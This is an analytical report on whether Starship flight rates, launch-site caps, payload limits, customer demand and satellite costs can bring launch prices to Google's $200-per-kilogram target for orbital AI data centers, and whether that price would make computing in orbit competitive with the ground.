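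The number of flights looks less extreme, since 180 is only 9% more than the 165 Falcon flights SpaceX made in 2025. But Starship has flown only 15 times since 2023, and only the last two flights reached orbit, carrying perhaps 100 tonnes of satellites in total. According to IT之家's *SpaceX计划将得州星舰发射频次提升至每年456次，正接受美国政府审查* (2026), SpaceX has never flown more than five Starships in a year from its Texas base. Google's rate of 180 a year averages 15 a month.

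### How steep the ramp would be

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect the launch rate to build up gradually, so the last years would need more flights than average to make up for the slower early years. The table shows four ways to fit 1,840 flights into the nine years from 2027 to 2035.

| Path | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | Share flown in the last two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
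| Same number every year | 204 | 204 | 204 | 204 | 204 | 22% |
| Equal yearly increases from 10 | 10 | 107 | 204 | 302 | 399 | 41% |
| 50% growth a year from 25 | 25 | 56 | 125 | 280 | 627 | 57% |
| 72% growth a year from 10 | 10 | 30 | 88 | 262 | 778 | 67% |

SpaceX flew four Starships in 2026 up to mid-November, so even ten in 2027 would be a big step. It would then need to reach 400 to 780 flights in 2035, which means growing by 50% or more a year for eight years. That would be much harder than the growth of Falcon, an already proven rocket, whose launches rose by 40% in 2024 and 23% in 2025.

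A late start would affect the price less than the flight count. If SpaceX followed the third path two years late, it would have made only about 800 of the 1,840 flights by the end of 2035. On Google's curve, the price would be about $260 per kilogram instead of $200.

As the Google team points out, 180 flights a year is far below SpaceX's own targets. Musk has said Starship could launch several times an hour in less than ten years, and even one launch an hour would be 8,760 a year. At 10,000 a year, SpaceX would complete Google's 1,840 flights in 67 days.

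These targets are weak evidence, given SpaceX's record with Starship. In 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, raised the yearly limit at the Texas base from five flights to 25. SpaceX has not yet flown more than five in a year. Musk also hoped to recover both stages at the base by the end of 2026, but in November SpaceX recovered only the upper stage.

### Flight caps and launch pads

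Each Starship site needs an environmental review before SpaceX can fly there regularly, and the review sets a maximum number of launches a year. The FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) gives the current limit at Starbase, in Texas, and describes two proposed increases.

| Site | Launches a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Starbase, Texas | 25 | Authorized |
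| Launch Complex 39A, Kennedy Space Center, Florida | 44 | Environmental approval in early 2026, which did not include a license |
| Space Launch Complex 37, Cape Canaveral, Florida | 76 | Air Force approval in November 2025, subject to an FAA study of airspace |
| **Total** | **145** | |
| Total with the first increase at Starbase, to 100 | 220 | Review began in October 2026 |
| Total with the second increase at Starbase, to 456 | 576 | Same review |

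The figure of 44 launches comes from E&E News' *Feds issue environmental approval for SpaceX rocket launches in Florida*, and the figure of 76 from the Department of the Air Force's *Star ship Super Heavy Launch*. Bower's *Proposal* (2026) reports that SpaceX has since applied for an FAA license for those 76 launches.

The total of 145 flights a year is below Google's average. If SpaceX flew 145 times every year from the start of 2027, it would not complete 1,840 flights until 2039. The first increase at Starbase could allow it to exceed the average, but on the 50% growth path it would pass 220 flights in 2033 and 576 in 2035.

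The review of the increases is at an early stage. Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026) gives 7 December as the deadline for public comments, and a draft study will follow. The only alternative the FAA will consider is leaving the limit at 25. In the second phase SpaceX could launch only from Monday to Friday, so 456 flights a year would average almost two every weekday.

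SpaceX would also need enough pads. Two at Starbase, one at Launch Complex 39A and two at Launch Complex 37 would give it five. Each pad would have to launch a Starship every ten days to reach 180 flights a year, or every 56 hours to reach 780. SpaceX launched Falcons about once a week from each of three pads in 2025, so ten days is a reasonable goal for a mature rocket, though the last two Starship flights were 46 days apart.

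Failures would make the schedule tighter. An engine shut down early during the September flight and cut the mission short, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return* (2026). If one accident a year grounded Starship for two months, SpaceX would have to fly 18 times a month instead of 15 during the other ten months to reach 180.

In a 2024 study of solar power satellites, NASA assumed a lower rate of 104 Starship launches a year, beginning around 2040. It concluded that this would take five to ten times the ground infrastructure Starship had at the time, all of it reserved for the one project, and it knew of no plans to expand launch capacity that far. It listed limits of about five launches a year at Starbase and fewer than 20 at Launch Complex 39A. Those limits have since risen a great deal. At 104 launches a year, Google's 1,840 flights would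 take almost 18 years.

SpaceX plans to add launch capacity with a new base in Louisiana. Aviation Week's *SpaceX Unveils 10-Pad Spaceport In Louisiana For Starship* reports that it will have ten launch and landing complexes and that construction will start in 2027. SpaceX plans to invest $100 billion there, and Szondy (2026), in *SpaceX to build world's largest spaceport in Louisiana*, writes that the site could support more than 10,000 launches a year. The base probably won't contribute much before 2030. At Launch Complex 37, the Air Force approved the site 21 months after announcing its review, and SpaceX still cannot launch there.

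The base's $100 billion cost makes sense only if SpaceX flies far more often than Google assumes. Over 1,840 flights, it comes to $54 million a flight, or about $270 per kilogram, which is more than Google's target for the whole launch price. Over 100,000 flights, it comes to $5 per kilogram.

### Rockets and propellant

The number of rockets SpaceX would have to build depends almost entirely on how many times it can reuse each one. The table uses the $90 million construction cost from the previous section.

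| Uses of each vehicle | Vehicles for 1,840 flights | New vehicles a year at 180 flights | New vehicles a year at 780 flights | Construction cost a year at 180 flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,840 | 180 | 780 | $16 billion |
| 2 | 920 | 90 | 390 | $8 billion |
| 10 | 184 | 18 | 78 | $1.6 billion |
| 100 | 18 | 2 | 8 | $160 million |

If each booster and upper stage flew ten times, SpaceX would have to build one of each about every three weeks, which seems manageable for a company that built several of each in 2026. If it could reuse only the boosters, it would have to build a new upper stage every two days.

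Turnaround time determines how many vehicles SpaceX needs in service at once. If each one flew once a month, 180 flights a year would take 15 vehicles, and 780 flights would take 65.

National fuel supply is unlikely to be a problem, but getting the fuel to the pad could be. A flight burns about 5,200 tonnes of propellant, of which about 1,130 tonnes is methane and the rest oxygen. At 180 flights a year, SpaceX would use about 200,000 tonnes of methane. The United States exports roughly 100 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas, which is mostly methane, each year. But delivering the methane for each launch would take 57 trips by a tanker truck carrying 20 tonnes. That is about 28 trips a day at 180 flights a year and about 120 a day at 780.

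SpaceX would also need about 730,000 tonnes of liquid oxygen a year. Separating that oxygen from air typically takes 500 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so production would draw a constant 42 megawatts. SpaceX seems to have planned for this in Louisiana. TechSpot's *SpaceX will build a $100 billion Starbase in Louisiana* lists propellant production, power generation and deep-water shipping among the site's facilities.

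### Airspace and the atmosphere

The FAA closes airspace for each Starship launch in case debris falls on aircraft. The closures can extend far from the pad. For the ninth flight, in 2025, they covered part of the Bahamas and the Turks and Caicos Islands, according to the FAA's *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site*. An upper stage that returns hours later needs another closure, so 180 flights a year would need at least 360 closures. At 780 flights a year, the FAA would have to close airspace more than four times a day.

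Airlines have already objected to plans for Starship launches in Florida, where the airspace is busy. Tribou reports in *FAA dismisses airline, sonic boom concerns* that the FAA still supported up to 44 launches a year from Launch Complex 39A. The two Florida sites together would have up to 120 a year.

SpaceX has told the FAA that airspace rules, not its rockets, are keeping it from 10,000 launches a year, according to TecStudio's *SpaceX diz à FAA que regras de espaço aéreo, e não foguetes* (2026). That may become true, but SpaceX is a long way from using even the 25 launches it is already allowed at Starbase. The government is sympathetic, and in August 2026 the FAA published a notice in the Federal Register (2026) asking for ideas on where to put new spaceports and how to give launches priority in some airspace. The FAA forecasts 2,000 to 4,000 licensed launches by all companies over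 the next decade, so the Starships in Google's scenario would account for between half and almost all of them.

The effect on the atmosphere is harder to estimate. Each flight would burn 1,130 tonnes of methane and produce about 3,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so 180 flights would emit about 560,000 tonnes a year. Airliners emit more than a thousand times as much, but a rocket releases part of its exhaust far above the altitude where they fly. According to NASA, nobody knows exactly how rocket exhaust in the upper atmosphere affects the climate, though researchers widely assume it does more harm there than near the ground.

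Satellites in low orbit also come back down. If SpaceX launched 36,000 tonnes of satellites every year and each lasted five years, about the same mass would eventually burn up in the atmosphere each year.

### How much Starship can carry to Google's orbit

The 200-tonne payload is for a low orbit that suits the rocket. Google's dawn-dusk orbit at 650 km takes more energy for two reasons.

The larger one is the Earth's rotation. A rocket that launches due east from Texas gets about 0.4 km/s from it. A sun-synchronous orbit passes close to the poles and runs slightly against the rotation, so the rocket loses that help and has to make up almost another 0.1 km/s. Climbing from 200 km to 650 km takes a further 0.25 km/s, so the upper stage has to supply about 0.75 km/s more in total.

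Google's paper does not estimate the payload lost, but the rocket equation gives a rough answer. Suppose that the upper stage weighs 170 tonnes with its landing propellant and that its exhaust leaves at 3.65 km/s. It reaches the low orbit weighing 370 tonnes, including 200 tonnes of cargo. If it starts with the same total mass but has to gain another 0.75 km/s, the mass that arrives is

370 t × e^(−0.75 ÷ 3.65) ≈ 301 t

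Subtracting the stage's own 170 tonnes leaves 131 tonnes for cargo. The total mass in orbit falls by less than a fifth, but the cargo falls by a third because the stage's mass stays the same. A heavier upper stage would lose even more of its cargo.

| Case | Cargo per flight (t) | Price per kg if a flight sells for $40 million | Flights for a 4,140-tonne data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit, due east | 200 | $200 | 21 |
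| Sun-synchronous, released low | 153 | $260 | 28 |
| Sun-synchronous at 650 km | 131 | $305 | 32 |

At $305 per kilogram, the launched power price of a Starlink v2 mini rises from $810 to about $1,240 per kilowatt-year. Google's target of $200 per kilogram therefore applies to an orbit that its satellites would not use.

The middle row rests on the assumption that satellites climb to 650 km with their own thrusters. *Starship Flight 15* (David, 2026) describes how SpaceX's new Starlink satellites raise their orbits this way after release. Electric thrusters need little propellant, but they are slow, and at low altitude the thin air drags on satellites with large panels.

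The number of flights depends on how much of the 370,000 tonnes in Google's scenario is AI satellites going to 650 km, since most of the cargo could go to other orbits. If a quarter of the mass went to 650 km, SpaceX would need about 2,080 flights instead of 1,800. If all of it did, SpaceX would need 2,800.

Google would also have trouble using Starbase, the site with the most room to grow. The FAA notice limits launches there to headings between 40 and 115 degrees, roughly northeast to east-southeast, but a rocket bound for a sun-synchronous orbit would have to fly almost due south or due north. Without a turn in flight, the permitted headings lead to orbits that reach about 55 degrees of latitude, and moving from one of those into a near-polar orbit would take a velocity change of over 5 km/s. The 456 flights a year could still add to SpaceX's experience, but they would be of little use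 for launching Google's satellites. SpaceX launched Google's prototype from Vandenberg in California, which is not one of the three Starship sites in the table of caps.

### When the cargo bay fills up first

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite the Falcon's limited cargo space as a reason $200 is unlikely without a rocket like Starship. Volume could limit Starship too. SpaceX has advertised about 1,000 cubic meters of cargo space, so a full load of 200 tonnes would have to average about 200 kg per cubic meter.

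Volume would be tight for SpaceX's AI1 satellites. At about 2.1 tonnes each, 95 of them would make up a 200-tonne payload, with 10.5 cubic meters for each. Each satellite has about 600 square meters of solar panels, which would take up 6 cubic meters if they fold into layers 1 cm thick, including the gaps. A radiator of 110 square meters, 3 cm thick, would take up another 3.3 cubic meters. That leaves just over 1 cubic meter for the chips, engines, lasers and structure.

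Only the tighter of the two limits determines how many satellites Starship can carry. If only 60 fit, they would weigh about 126 tonnes, which Starship could carry to 650 km. Thinner panels would then save more money than a more powerful rocket.

### Blue Origin and the talks with SpaceX

In November 2026, Google chose New Glenn, Blue Origin's heavy rocket, rather than Starship for its next large step (Beals, *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*, 2026). New Glenn will carry several satellites to a sun-synchronous orbit (钛媒体, *谷歌选择蓝色起源“新格伦”火箭执行太空AI计算项目发射任务*). The launch is due in the first quarter of 2029, and each satellite will have about as much computing capacity as one data center rack (EconoTimes, *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch*, 2026).

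SpaceX may still get later launches. In May 2026, a Google spokesperson confirmed discussions with "SpaceX and others" about Suncatcher (McLaughlin, 2026, *Google in Talks With SpaceX, Others About Future Launches for Project Suncatcher*). Google did not say what prices they had discussed.

New Glenn is suitable for a test, but in its present form it can't get to $200 per kilogram. Blue Origin advertises 45 tonnes to low orbit, so a full flight at that price would sell for $9 million. The company recovers the booster but throws away the upper stage, so the $9 million would have to pay for a new upper stage on every flight. Capacity is also a problem. Turyshev's 100 kW computing satellites weigh about 4.9 tonnes each, so New Glenn could lift nine to low orbit and fewer to Google's orbit. A cluster of 81 would weigh about 400 tonnes and take at least nine New Glenn flights, compared with three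 or four flights by a Starship carrying 131 tonnes.

### One learning curve or several

Google's curve counts only the mass that SpaceX launches. If other companies launched half of the 370,000 tonnes, SpaceX would end up one doubling short, and its price would fall only to $250 instead of $200. Some experience would spread between companies through shared suppliers and staff who change jobs. That would reduce the shortfall, but nobody has measured by how much.

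Competition could easily make up for SpaceX flying less. If a rival forced SpaceX to cut its margin from 75% to 50%, the price would halve, the same drop the learning curve predicts from launching 8.6 times the mass. Even if flying less made SpaceX's launch costs 25% higher, the price would be about 37% lower than without the rival.

A newcomer also has to launch less mass to double its experience. At a 20% learning rate, a company that had launched 200 tonnes could cut its price by 77% by the time it reached 20,000 tonnes. That total is about a twentieth of what Google's projection requires SpaceX to launch, and Blue Origin would need about 440 full New Glenn flights to reach it. The final price would depend on the starting price, and Google has not disclosed what it is paying for the 2029 launch.

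## Who would pay for the launches that make launch cheap

SpaceX will fly 1,840 Starships only if it has enough cargo to fill them, and the amount of cargo depends on the launch price. This makes Google's argument partly circular. On the learning curve, the price falls only as SpaceX launches more mass, but companies will want orbital data centers in large numbers only after the price has fallen.

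Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think launches are unlikely to keep growing fast enough unless companies other than SpaceX also build large commercial constellations. They suggest AI computing in space as one source of demand for launches, in which case orbital data centers would have to help create the low launch prices they depend on.

The launch price falls gradually, so other customers could pay for the early launches that bring it down. But each doubling of the total mass launched takes twice as much cargo as the one before, at a price 20% lower, so it costs customers 60% more.

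### The launch bill

Google does not estimate what all these launches would cost customers, but its inputs are enough to calculate it. Adding up the price of every tonne along the curve gives

total = P₀ × M₀ ÷ (1 − b) × [(M ÷ M₀)^(1 − b) − 1]

With a starting price of $1,800 per kilogram, a starting mass of 400 tonnes and a 20% learning rate, launching another 370,000 tonnes costs about $108 billion, or an average of $290 per kilogram. The last column below shows how much of that total is the excess over $200 per kilogram.

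| Cumulative launched mass (t) | Price reached ($/kg) | Total launch bill ($ billion) | Average price paid ($/kg) | Paid above $200/kg ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,600 | 470 | 17 | 660 | 12 |
| 102,400 | 300 | 45 | 440 | 24 |
| 204,800 | 240 | 72 | 350 | 31 |
| 370,400 | 200 | 108 | 290 | 34 |

Launching the same cargo at the target price would cost $74 billion. Customers who launch before the price falls that far would pay $34 billion more, about 70% of it for the first 102,000 tonnes.

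The large technology companies could afford this. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, from October 2026, puts capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The launch bill is about 15% of that one-year total, or 1.5% a year if spread over ten years.

For the launch business, however, $108 billion is a huge sum, about 42 times the $2.57 billion that SpaceX earned from launch services in 2025. If launches grew by 50% a year, customers would have to spend about $27 billion in 2035 alone.

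The bill also depends on where Google starts the curve. If the curve starts from the 7,400 tonnes SpaceX had launched by March 2026, the same cargo costs about $260 billion to launch at a starting price of $1,800 per kilogram, or $530 billion at $3,600. Customers would have spent two to five times as much as with Google's starting point, and the price would still be above $500 per kilogram.

### How much computing 370,000 tonnes could carry

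If every satellite on these flights were an AI satellite, and each weighed about 20 kilograms per kilowatt like the Starlink v2 mini, 370,000 tonnes of them would have about 18 gigawatts of solar panels. This figure is not in Google's paper either, but it follows from the mass and power it gives for the v2 mini.

Not all 18 gigawatts would be running at once. Satellites that last five years would start to retire halfway through a ten-year program, so only half would be in service at the end if the number of launches stayed the same each year. If launches grew by 50% a year, most of the satellites would be less than five years old at the end and still in service.

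| Design | Total launched (GW) | In service at the end, equal yearly launches (GW) | In service at the end, 50% yearly growth (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink v2 mini, panel output | 18 | 9 | 16 |
| SpaceX's AI1, average computing | 21 | 10 | 18 |
| Turyshev's sample cluster, computing | 7.6 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

Capacity on the ground is growing much faster. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by the research organization Forethought, puts the cost of building and running a grid-connected data center at about $38 billion per gigawatt over five years. According to Tom's Hardware, the four companies' capital spending was about $410 billion in 2025, enough for 11 gigawatts at that rate. Their plans for 2026 would pay for up to 20 gigawatts. These are rough equivalents, since some of the money goes to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, and a data center may open years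 after the spending starts. But they suggest that a decade of Starship launches would carry about as much computing as the four companies can now buy in one or two years.

Forethought also cites forecasts of perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centers on the ground by 2030. If those forecasts are even roughly right, AI companies need enough computing to fill the rockets several times over. But they may not want to put it in orbit while launch is still expensive.

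### Plans and signed orders

Starlink, SpaceX's own internet service, is the most dependable source of cargo. In January 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio frequencies that American satellites use, raised the number of second-generation Starlink satellites SpaceX may launch to 15,000 and put off a decision on the rest. SpaceX plans 42,000 Starlinks in all, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026).

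If each satellite weighs about 2 tonnes and lasts five years, keeping 15,000 Starlink satellites in orbit takes 6,000 tonnes of launches a year, or 60,000 tonnes over a decade. On Google's curve, that would bring the price to about $360 per kilogram. Maintaining 42,000 satellites would take 168,000 tonnes over a decade and bring the price to about $260. Starlink could therefore pay for many of the launches needed to lower the price before anyone built an orbital data center, provided that enough people subscribe to support a network that size.

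SpaceX's plan for AI satellites is far larger. In January 2026 it asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million of them to meet "the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI" (Fortune, 2026). That is about 70 times the roughly 14,000 active satellites that Scientific American counted in orbit at the time. The FCC approved the constellation, called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, reports that the satellites will be 70 to 75 meters in size and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km.

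The approval requires SpaceX to launch one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the constellation by November 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If each satellite weighs 2.1 tonnes, like AI1, the first 10% comes to 210,000 tonnes. Adding 42,000 Starlinks brings the total to 378,000 tonnes, slightly more than all the cargo in Google's scenario. SpaceX could therefore supply all the cargo itself if it carried out both plans on time, although Google thinks this kind of growth is unlikely without other companies' constellations.

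But the approval does not commit SpaceX to spending anything. The company can meet the first deadline, seven years away, with a single satellite. According to Particle.news' *SpaceX Files FCC Plan*, the FCC normally wants half of a constellation in orbit within six years and all of it within nine, but SpaceX asked for a waiver and gave no schedule or cost estimate. SpaceX also asked to be excused from posting a bond worth millions of dollars, Finviz reports. It has warned investors that its orbital computing plans are unproven and may never become commercially viable (Satellite Today, 2026).

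The first 100,000 Starmind satellites would also need computers. At AI1's average of 120 kilowatts each, they would run 12 gigawatts of chips. Forethought puts computing hardware at $25.6 billion per gigawatt, so the hardware would cost about $310 billion, nearly three times the launch bill for the entire curve.

Blue Origin also applied in March 2026 to launch 51,600 data-center satellites under the name Project Sunrise, Quiroz-Gutierrez writes. By late November the FCC had approved only SpaceX's application. At 2.1 tonnes each, Blue Origin's satellites would weigh about 108,000 tonnes in total, but the company would presumably launch them on its own rockets, which would not add to SpaceX's launch experience.

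The same is true of the largest launch order any customer has signed. On 3 December 2026, Amazon (2026) announced that it had bought 120 launches on Blue Origin's New Glenn, starting in 2029, to carry more than 5,000 internet satellites. Fifty launches are on the current version and 70 are on a larger one. If the larger rocket carries 70 tonnes, full loads would total about 7,200 tonnes, or 2% of Google's 370,000.

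Amazon's contract could be worth more than $10 billion, which would make it the largest launch order in history, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Breaks Its Own Record With Largest Launch Contract In History* (2026). If it costs $10 billion and every rocket flies full, Amazon would pay about $1,400 per kilogram, seven times Google's target, although the deal also includes dedicated launch and manufacturing facilities.

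| Source of cargo | Status | Possible mass (t) | Rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 Starlinks, kept up for ten years | Authorized; SpaceX is its own customer | 60,000 | Falcon 9 and Starship |
| 42,000 Starlinks, kept up for ten years | Planned, only partly authorized | 168,000 | Mostly Starship |
| First 10% of Starmind | Authorized, with a 2035 deadline | 210,000 | Starship |
| Project Sunrise | Filed | 108,000 | Presumably New Glenn |
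| Amazon's 120 launches | Signed contract | 7,200 | New Glenn |
| Google's 2029 launch | Launch agreement | Up to 45 | New Glenn |

Neither of the two outside orders in the table is for Starship.

Military and lunar missions would probably add less. SpaceX also builds Starshield, a military version of Starlink. NASA plans to test SpaceX's and Blue Origin's lunar landers in orbit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Seeks FCC Authority for Orbital Data Center* (2026). Lunar trips could use many launches because Starship has to refuel in orbit. If each trip took 12 refueling flights, the number NASA assumed for flights to geostationary orbit, one trip a year would add about 26,000 tonnes of cargo over a decade, including propellant.

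More demand would not lower prices immediately. Aviation Week's *Amazon Commits To 120 Additional New Glenn Launches* (2026) describes a launch industry short of rockets. While the shortage lasts, new orders give launch companies a reason to build more rockets but also let them keep prices high.

### Would early buyers pay more to avoid the grid?

Some AI companies might pay high launch prices to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Forethought describes companies that install their own gas turbines for the same reason. Musk's AI company, xAI, reportedly installed hundreds of megawatts of gas generation in Memphis.

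Forethought's cost estimates suggest what avoiding the wait for a grid connection might be worth. Over five years, a data center with its own power supply and enough batteries to run without the grid costs $42.5 billion per gigawatt, compared with $37.6 billion for one on the grid, a difference of $4,900 per kilowatt. A company willing to pay that much extra for an orbital data center could pay another $240 per kilogram for launch if its satellites had the v2 mini's mass per kilowatt, or another $100 if they had that of Turyshev's sample cluster.

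A buyer who would otherwise wait for the price to fall to $200/kg could then start much sooner, at $300 to $440/kg. On Google's curve, SpaceX would reach $440/kg after launching about 31,000 more tonnes and $300/kg after about 104,000, compared with 368,000 for $200/kg.

The premium may not exist, though. In Forethought's more optimistic case for ground data centers, one that runs on its own solar panels with gas as a backup costs $36.8 billion per gigawatt, slightly less than one on the grid. A company that can build a solar data center like this has no reason to pay extra for orbit. Gas turbines have a backlog of several years, but manufacturers can expand production.

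Orbit is also not yet the faster option. In Forethought's slow scenario, the first large group of orbital data centers goes up in 2031, when 1,095 launches carry about 4 gigawatts. Google's first heavy launch is due in 2029. A company that needs power in 2027 or 2028 will have to find it on the ground. By the time Starship can carry gigawatts, the queues for power on the ground may be shorter. Buyers with special needs, such as armed forces that want computing close to their satellites, might pay more, but they would need far fewer launches.

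### SpaceX as its own customer

SpaceX can avoid this circular problem more simply because it can launch its own AI satellites at cost, as it already does with Starlink. It also bought xAI, an AI developer that needs computing power.

Starship's launch costs depend more on reuse than on the cumulative mass launched. Forethought estimates that a flight would cost $41 million, or about $228 per kilogram, if SpaceX reused only the booster. If both stages flew ten times, the cost would fall to $14 million, or $93 per kilogram with 150 tonnes on board. Google estimates $60 per kilogram for ten uses. At $60 to $93 per kilogram, launching 370,000 tonnes would cost SpaceX $22 billion to $34 billion. Over ten years, that is $2.2 billion to $3.4 billion a year, about what SpaceX spent on developing Starship in 2025.

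SpaceX could therefore start launching AI satellites long before the market price reached $200. It would still need to pay for the satellites and chips and find customers for the computing, so the risk moves from the launch business to the AI business. Launching at cost is an advantage only when SpaceX has spare rockets. If another company would pay $40 million for a flight that costs $14 million, using that flight for Starmind means giving up $26 million.

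### Where this leaves Google

Google would have to buy launches from SpaceX, which wants to sell the same product. If a launch costs SpaceX $60 per kilogram and it charges a 75% margin, Google would pay $240 per kilogram, or $180 more than SpaceX pays to launch its own satellites. For satellites like the v2 mini, the difference is about $740 per kilowatt-year, which is more than a data center pays for electricity at the cheapest sites. For satellites as heavy as those in Turyshev's cluster, it is about $1,760. On a gigawatt of satellites, Google would pay $740 million to $1.8 billion a year more than SpaceX.

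SpaceX sells launches to rivals, and Amazon lists it among the companies that launch its internet satellites, which compete with Starlink. SpaceX may well prefer a sure profit on Google's launches to an uncertain one on its own computing. But unless another launch company forces it to, SpaceX has no reason to cut its price so far that Google's satellites are as cheap as its own.

Blue Origin is the obvious candidate, and Google's 2029 launch gives it some business. However, The Express Tribune's *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026) mentions delays and a launchpad explosion in May 2026. Blue Origin also studied a reusable upper stage from 2021 to 2025 and then shelved it, according to Forethought. It also plans to compete with Google through Project Sunrise.

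If most of the 370,000 tonnes is SpaceX's own payload, SpaceX could gain all the launch experience in Google's scenario while still charging outside customers far more than $200 per kilogram. Large constellations from other companies would give SpaceX's rivals enough business to expand, and give SpaceX a reason to compete for that business. The constellations Google says are needed may therefore matter more for their effect on price than for the tonnage they add.

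## Whether $200 per kilogram would make orbital computing competitive

Even if Google pays its target price of $200 per kilogram for launches, it would still have to buy the satellites and chips, operate them, and replace them after about five years. To be competitive, an orbital data center has to match the total cost of a kilowatt of computing on the ground over those five years.

*To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares the cost of a small cluster on the ground and in orbit. The cluster has 16 Nvidia B300 chips and draws 30.5 kW. Chips, servers and network equipment cost about $32,000 per kilowatt in either place. On the ground, the building and its power and cooling equipment cost $12,500 per kilowatt and last 15 years, so five years of use accounts for a third of that cost. Electricity at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour,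 staff and upkeep add $4,800 per kilowatt over the same five years.

For orbit, the table below uses Turyshev's working value of 40 kg per kilowatt and Harper's allowance of $8,000 per kilowatt for the satellite's panels, batteries, cooling, structure, shielding, communications and propulsion. Ground control and communications cost about $3,400 over five years at the rate Nishball and colleagues expect by the mid-2030s.

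Nobody can replace a failed chip in orbit, so Nishball and colleagues budget for 20% more capacity at the start. They also assume that radiation faults reduce working time by 5%. Together, these assumptions multiply the cost by 1.2 ÷ 0.95, or 1.26. For data centers on the ground, they add 5% for spares.

| Cost over five years | Ground ($/kW) | Orbit at $200/kg ($/kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | 32,300 | 32,200 |
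| Building, or satellite without chips | 4,200 | 8,000 |
| Launch | – | 8,000 |
| Electricity and operation | 4,800 | 3,400 |
| Spares and lost time | 2,100 | 13,600 |
| **Total** | **43,400** | **65,200** |

Computing in orbit costs 50% more than on the ground, and failures add more to the cost than launch does. The table leaves out interest, which would widen the gap. Nishball and colleagues assume a rate of 15% a year for orbit and 10.3% for the ground, because lenders would want a higher return from an unproven business. That difference alone raises the cost of the same chips from $1.81 to $2.00 an hour each.

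### When cheaper launch stops mattering

The next table changes only the launch price.

| Launch price ($/kg) | Launch cost ($/kW) | Launch's share of the total | Orbital total ($/kW) | Orbit ÷ ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 144,000 | 77% | 237,000 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 48% | 106,000 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 8,000 | 16% | 65,000 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 4% | 58,000 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 55,000 | 1.3 |

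At $3,600 per kilogram, halving the launch price cuts the total cost by 38%. At $200, halving it saves 8%, and at $50 only 2%. Once the price falls to about $100 to $200, an engineer can save more by making the satellite cheaper or the chips more reliable than by finding a cheaper rocket. In that sense $200 is a sensible target, even though Google took the number from studies of solar power satellites.

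The last row shows that, with these inputs, orbit would still be 27% more expensive even if launches were free. Harper is more hopeful and thinks orbital computing could compete widely at roughly $50 to $150 per kilogram. He compares the cost of building and launching a satellite with the cost of building a data center without its computers, which is $10 million to $14 million per megawatt. But the building will outlast three successive satellites, so the comparison favors orbit.

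### The cost of building the satellite

Harper's $8,000 per kilowatt is an estimate for a satellite that nobody has built. In the 2026 figures from Nishball and colleagues, the orbital cluster's equipment and services, excluding chips, cost $3.1 million, including $1.6 million for launch. The other $1.5 million works out to $49,000 per kilowatt, six times Harper's estimate. Using that figure in the table, with launch at $200 per kilogram, raises the orbital total to $117,000, or 2.7 times the cost on the ground.

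The price of space hardware depends heavily on how it is made. The International Space Station's radiators can remove 70 kW of heat and cost $340 million to $500 million, or at least $4.9 million per kilowatt. Forethought notes that solar cells made for traditional spacecraft cost $50 to $100 per watt, while the ordinary silicon cells on Starlink satellites cost $0.20 to $0.50. It estimates that a complete Starlink-style array costs about $1,200 per kilowatt, including extra area to make up for aging. That is well below the $4,000 at which Google's comparison with electricity would start to make orbit look better than it is.

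Cheap panels make Harper's figure of $8,000 per kilowatt possible, but it still assumes manufacturing methods close to the car industry's. His satellite has about 33 kg of equipment per kilowatt, excluding the computers, so the figure works out to roughly $240 per kilogram. Airliners cost around $1,000 per kilogram, even though they are built on production lines.

Turyshev calculates that to compete with equivalent infrastructure on the ground at $10,000 per kilowatt, a satellite with a mass of 40 kg per kilowatt must cost no more than $250 per kilogram to build and launch. A launch price of $200 per kilogram leaves $50 per kilogram, or $2,000 per kilowatt, to build the satellite. Each $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground links or operations lowers the $250 limit by $25. If the infrastructure on the ground costs $20,000 per kilowatt, the limit rises to $500 per kilogram, so orbit looks much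 better where building on the ground is expensive.

SpaceX's AI1 could do better because it is light, at about 18 kg per kilowatt of average computing if the company meets its specifications. If a failed chip wastes only its share of the satellite, as Forethought assumes, and the other inputs stay as above, AI1 would have to cost about $4,100 per kilowatt to build and launch, excluding chips, to match data centers on the ground. At $200 per kilogram, launch takes $3,600 of that, which leaves about $60,000 to build a two-tonne satellite without its chips. If launch costs SpaceX $60 per kilogram, that budget rises to about $370,000. This would still be very cheap for a spacecraft, but a mass producer might aim for it.

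### Chips that nobody can replace

Forethought estimates that about 9% of chips would fail each year, based on a cluster of 16,384 chips at Meta that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. At that rate, 62% of the chips would still work after five years. When a chip fails in orbit, the panels, radiators and launch that served it are wasted too, so Forethought adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips.

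The 38% looks slightly too high. It is the share of chips that have failed by the end of the five years, but most of those chips work for part of that time. Averaged over the period, about 80% of the chips are running, so 25% more satellites would deliver the same total computing. An operator who has promised customers constant capacity would need more satellites than that, or would have to keep launching replacements.

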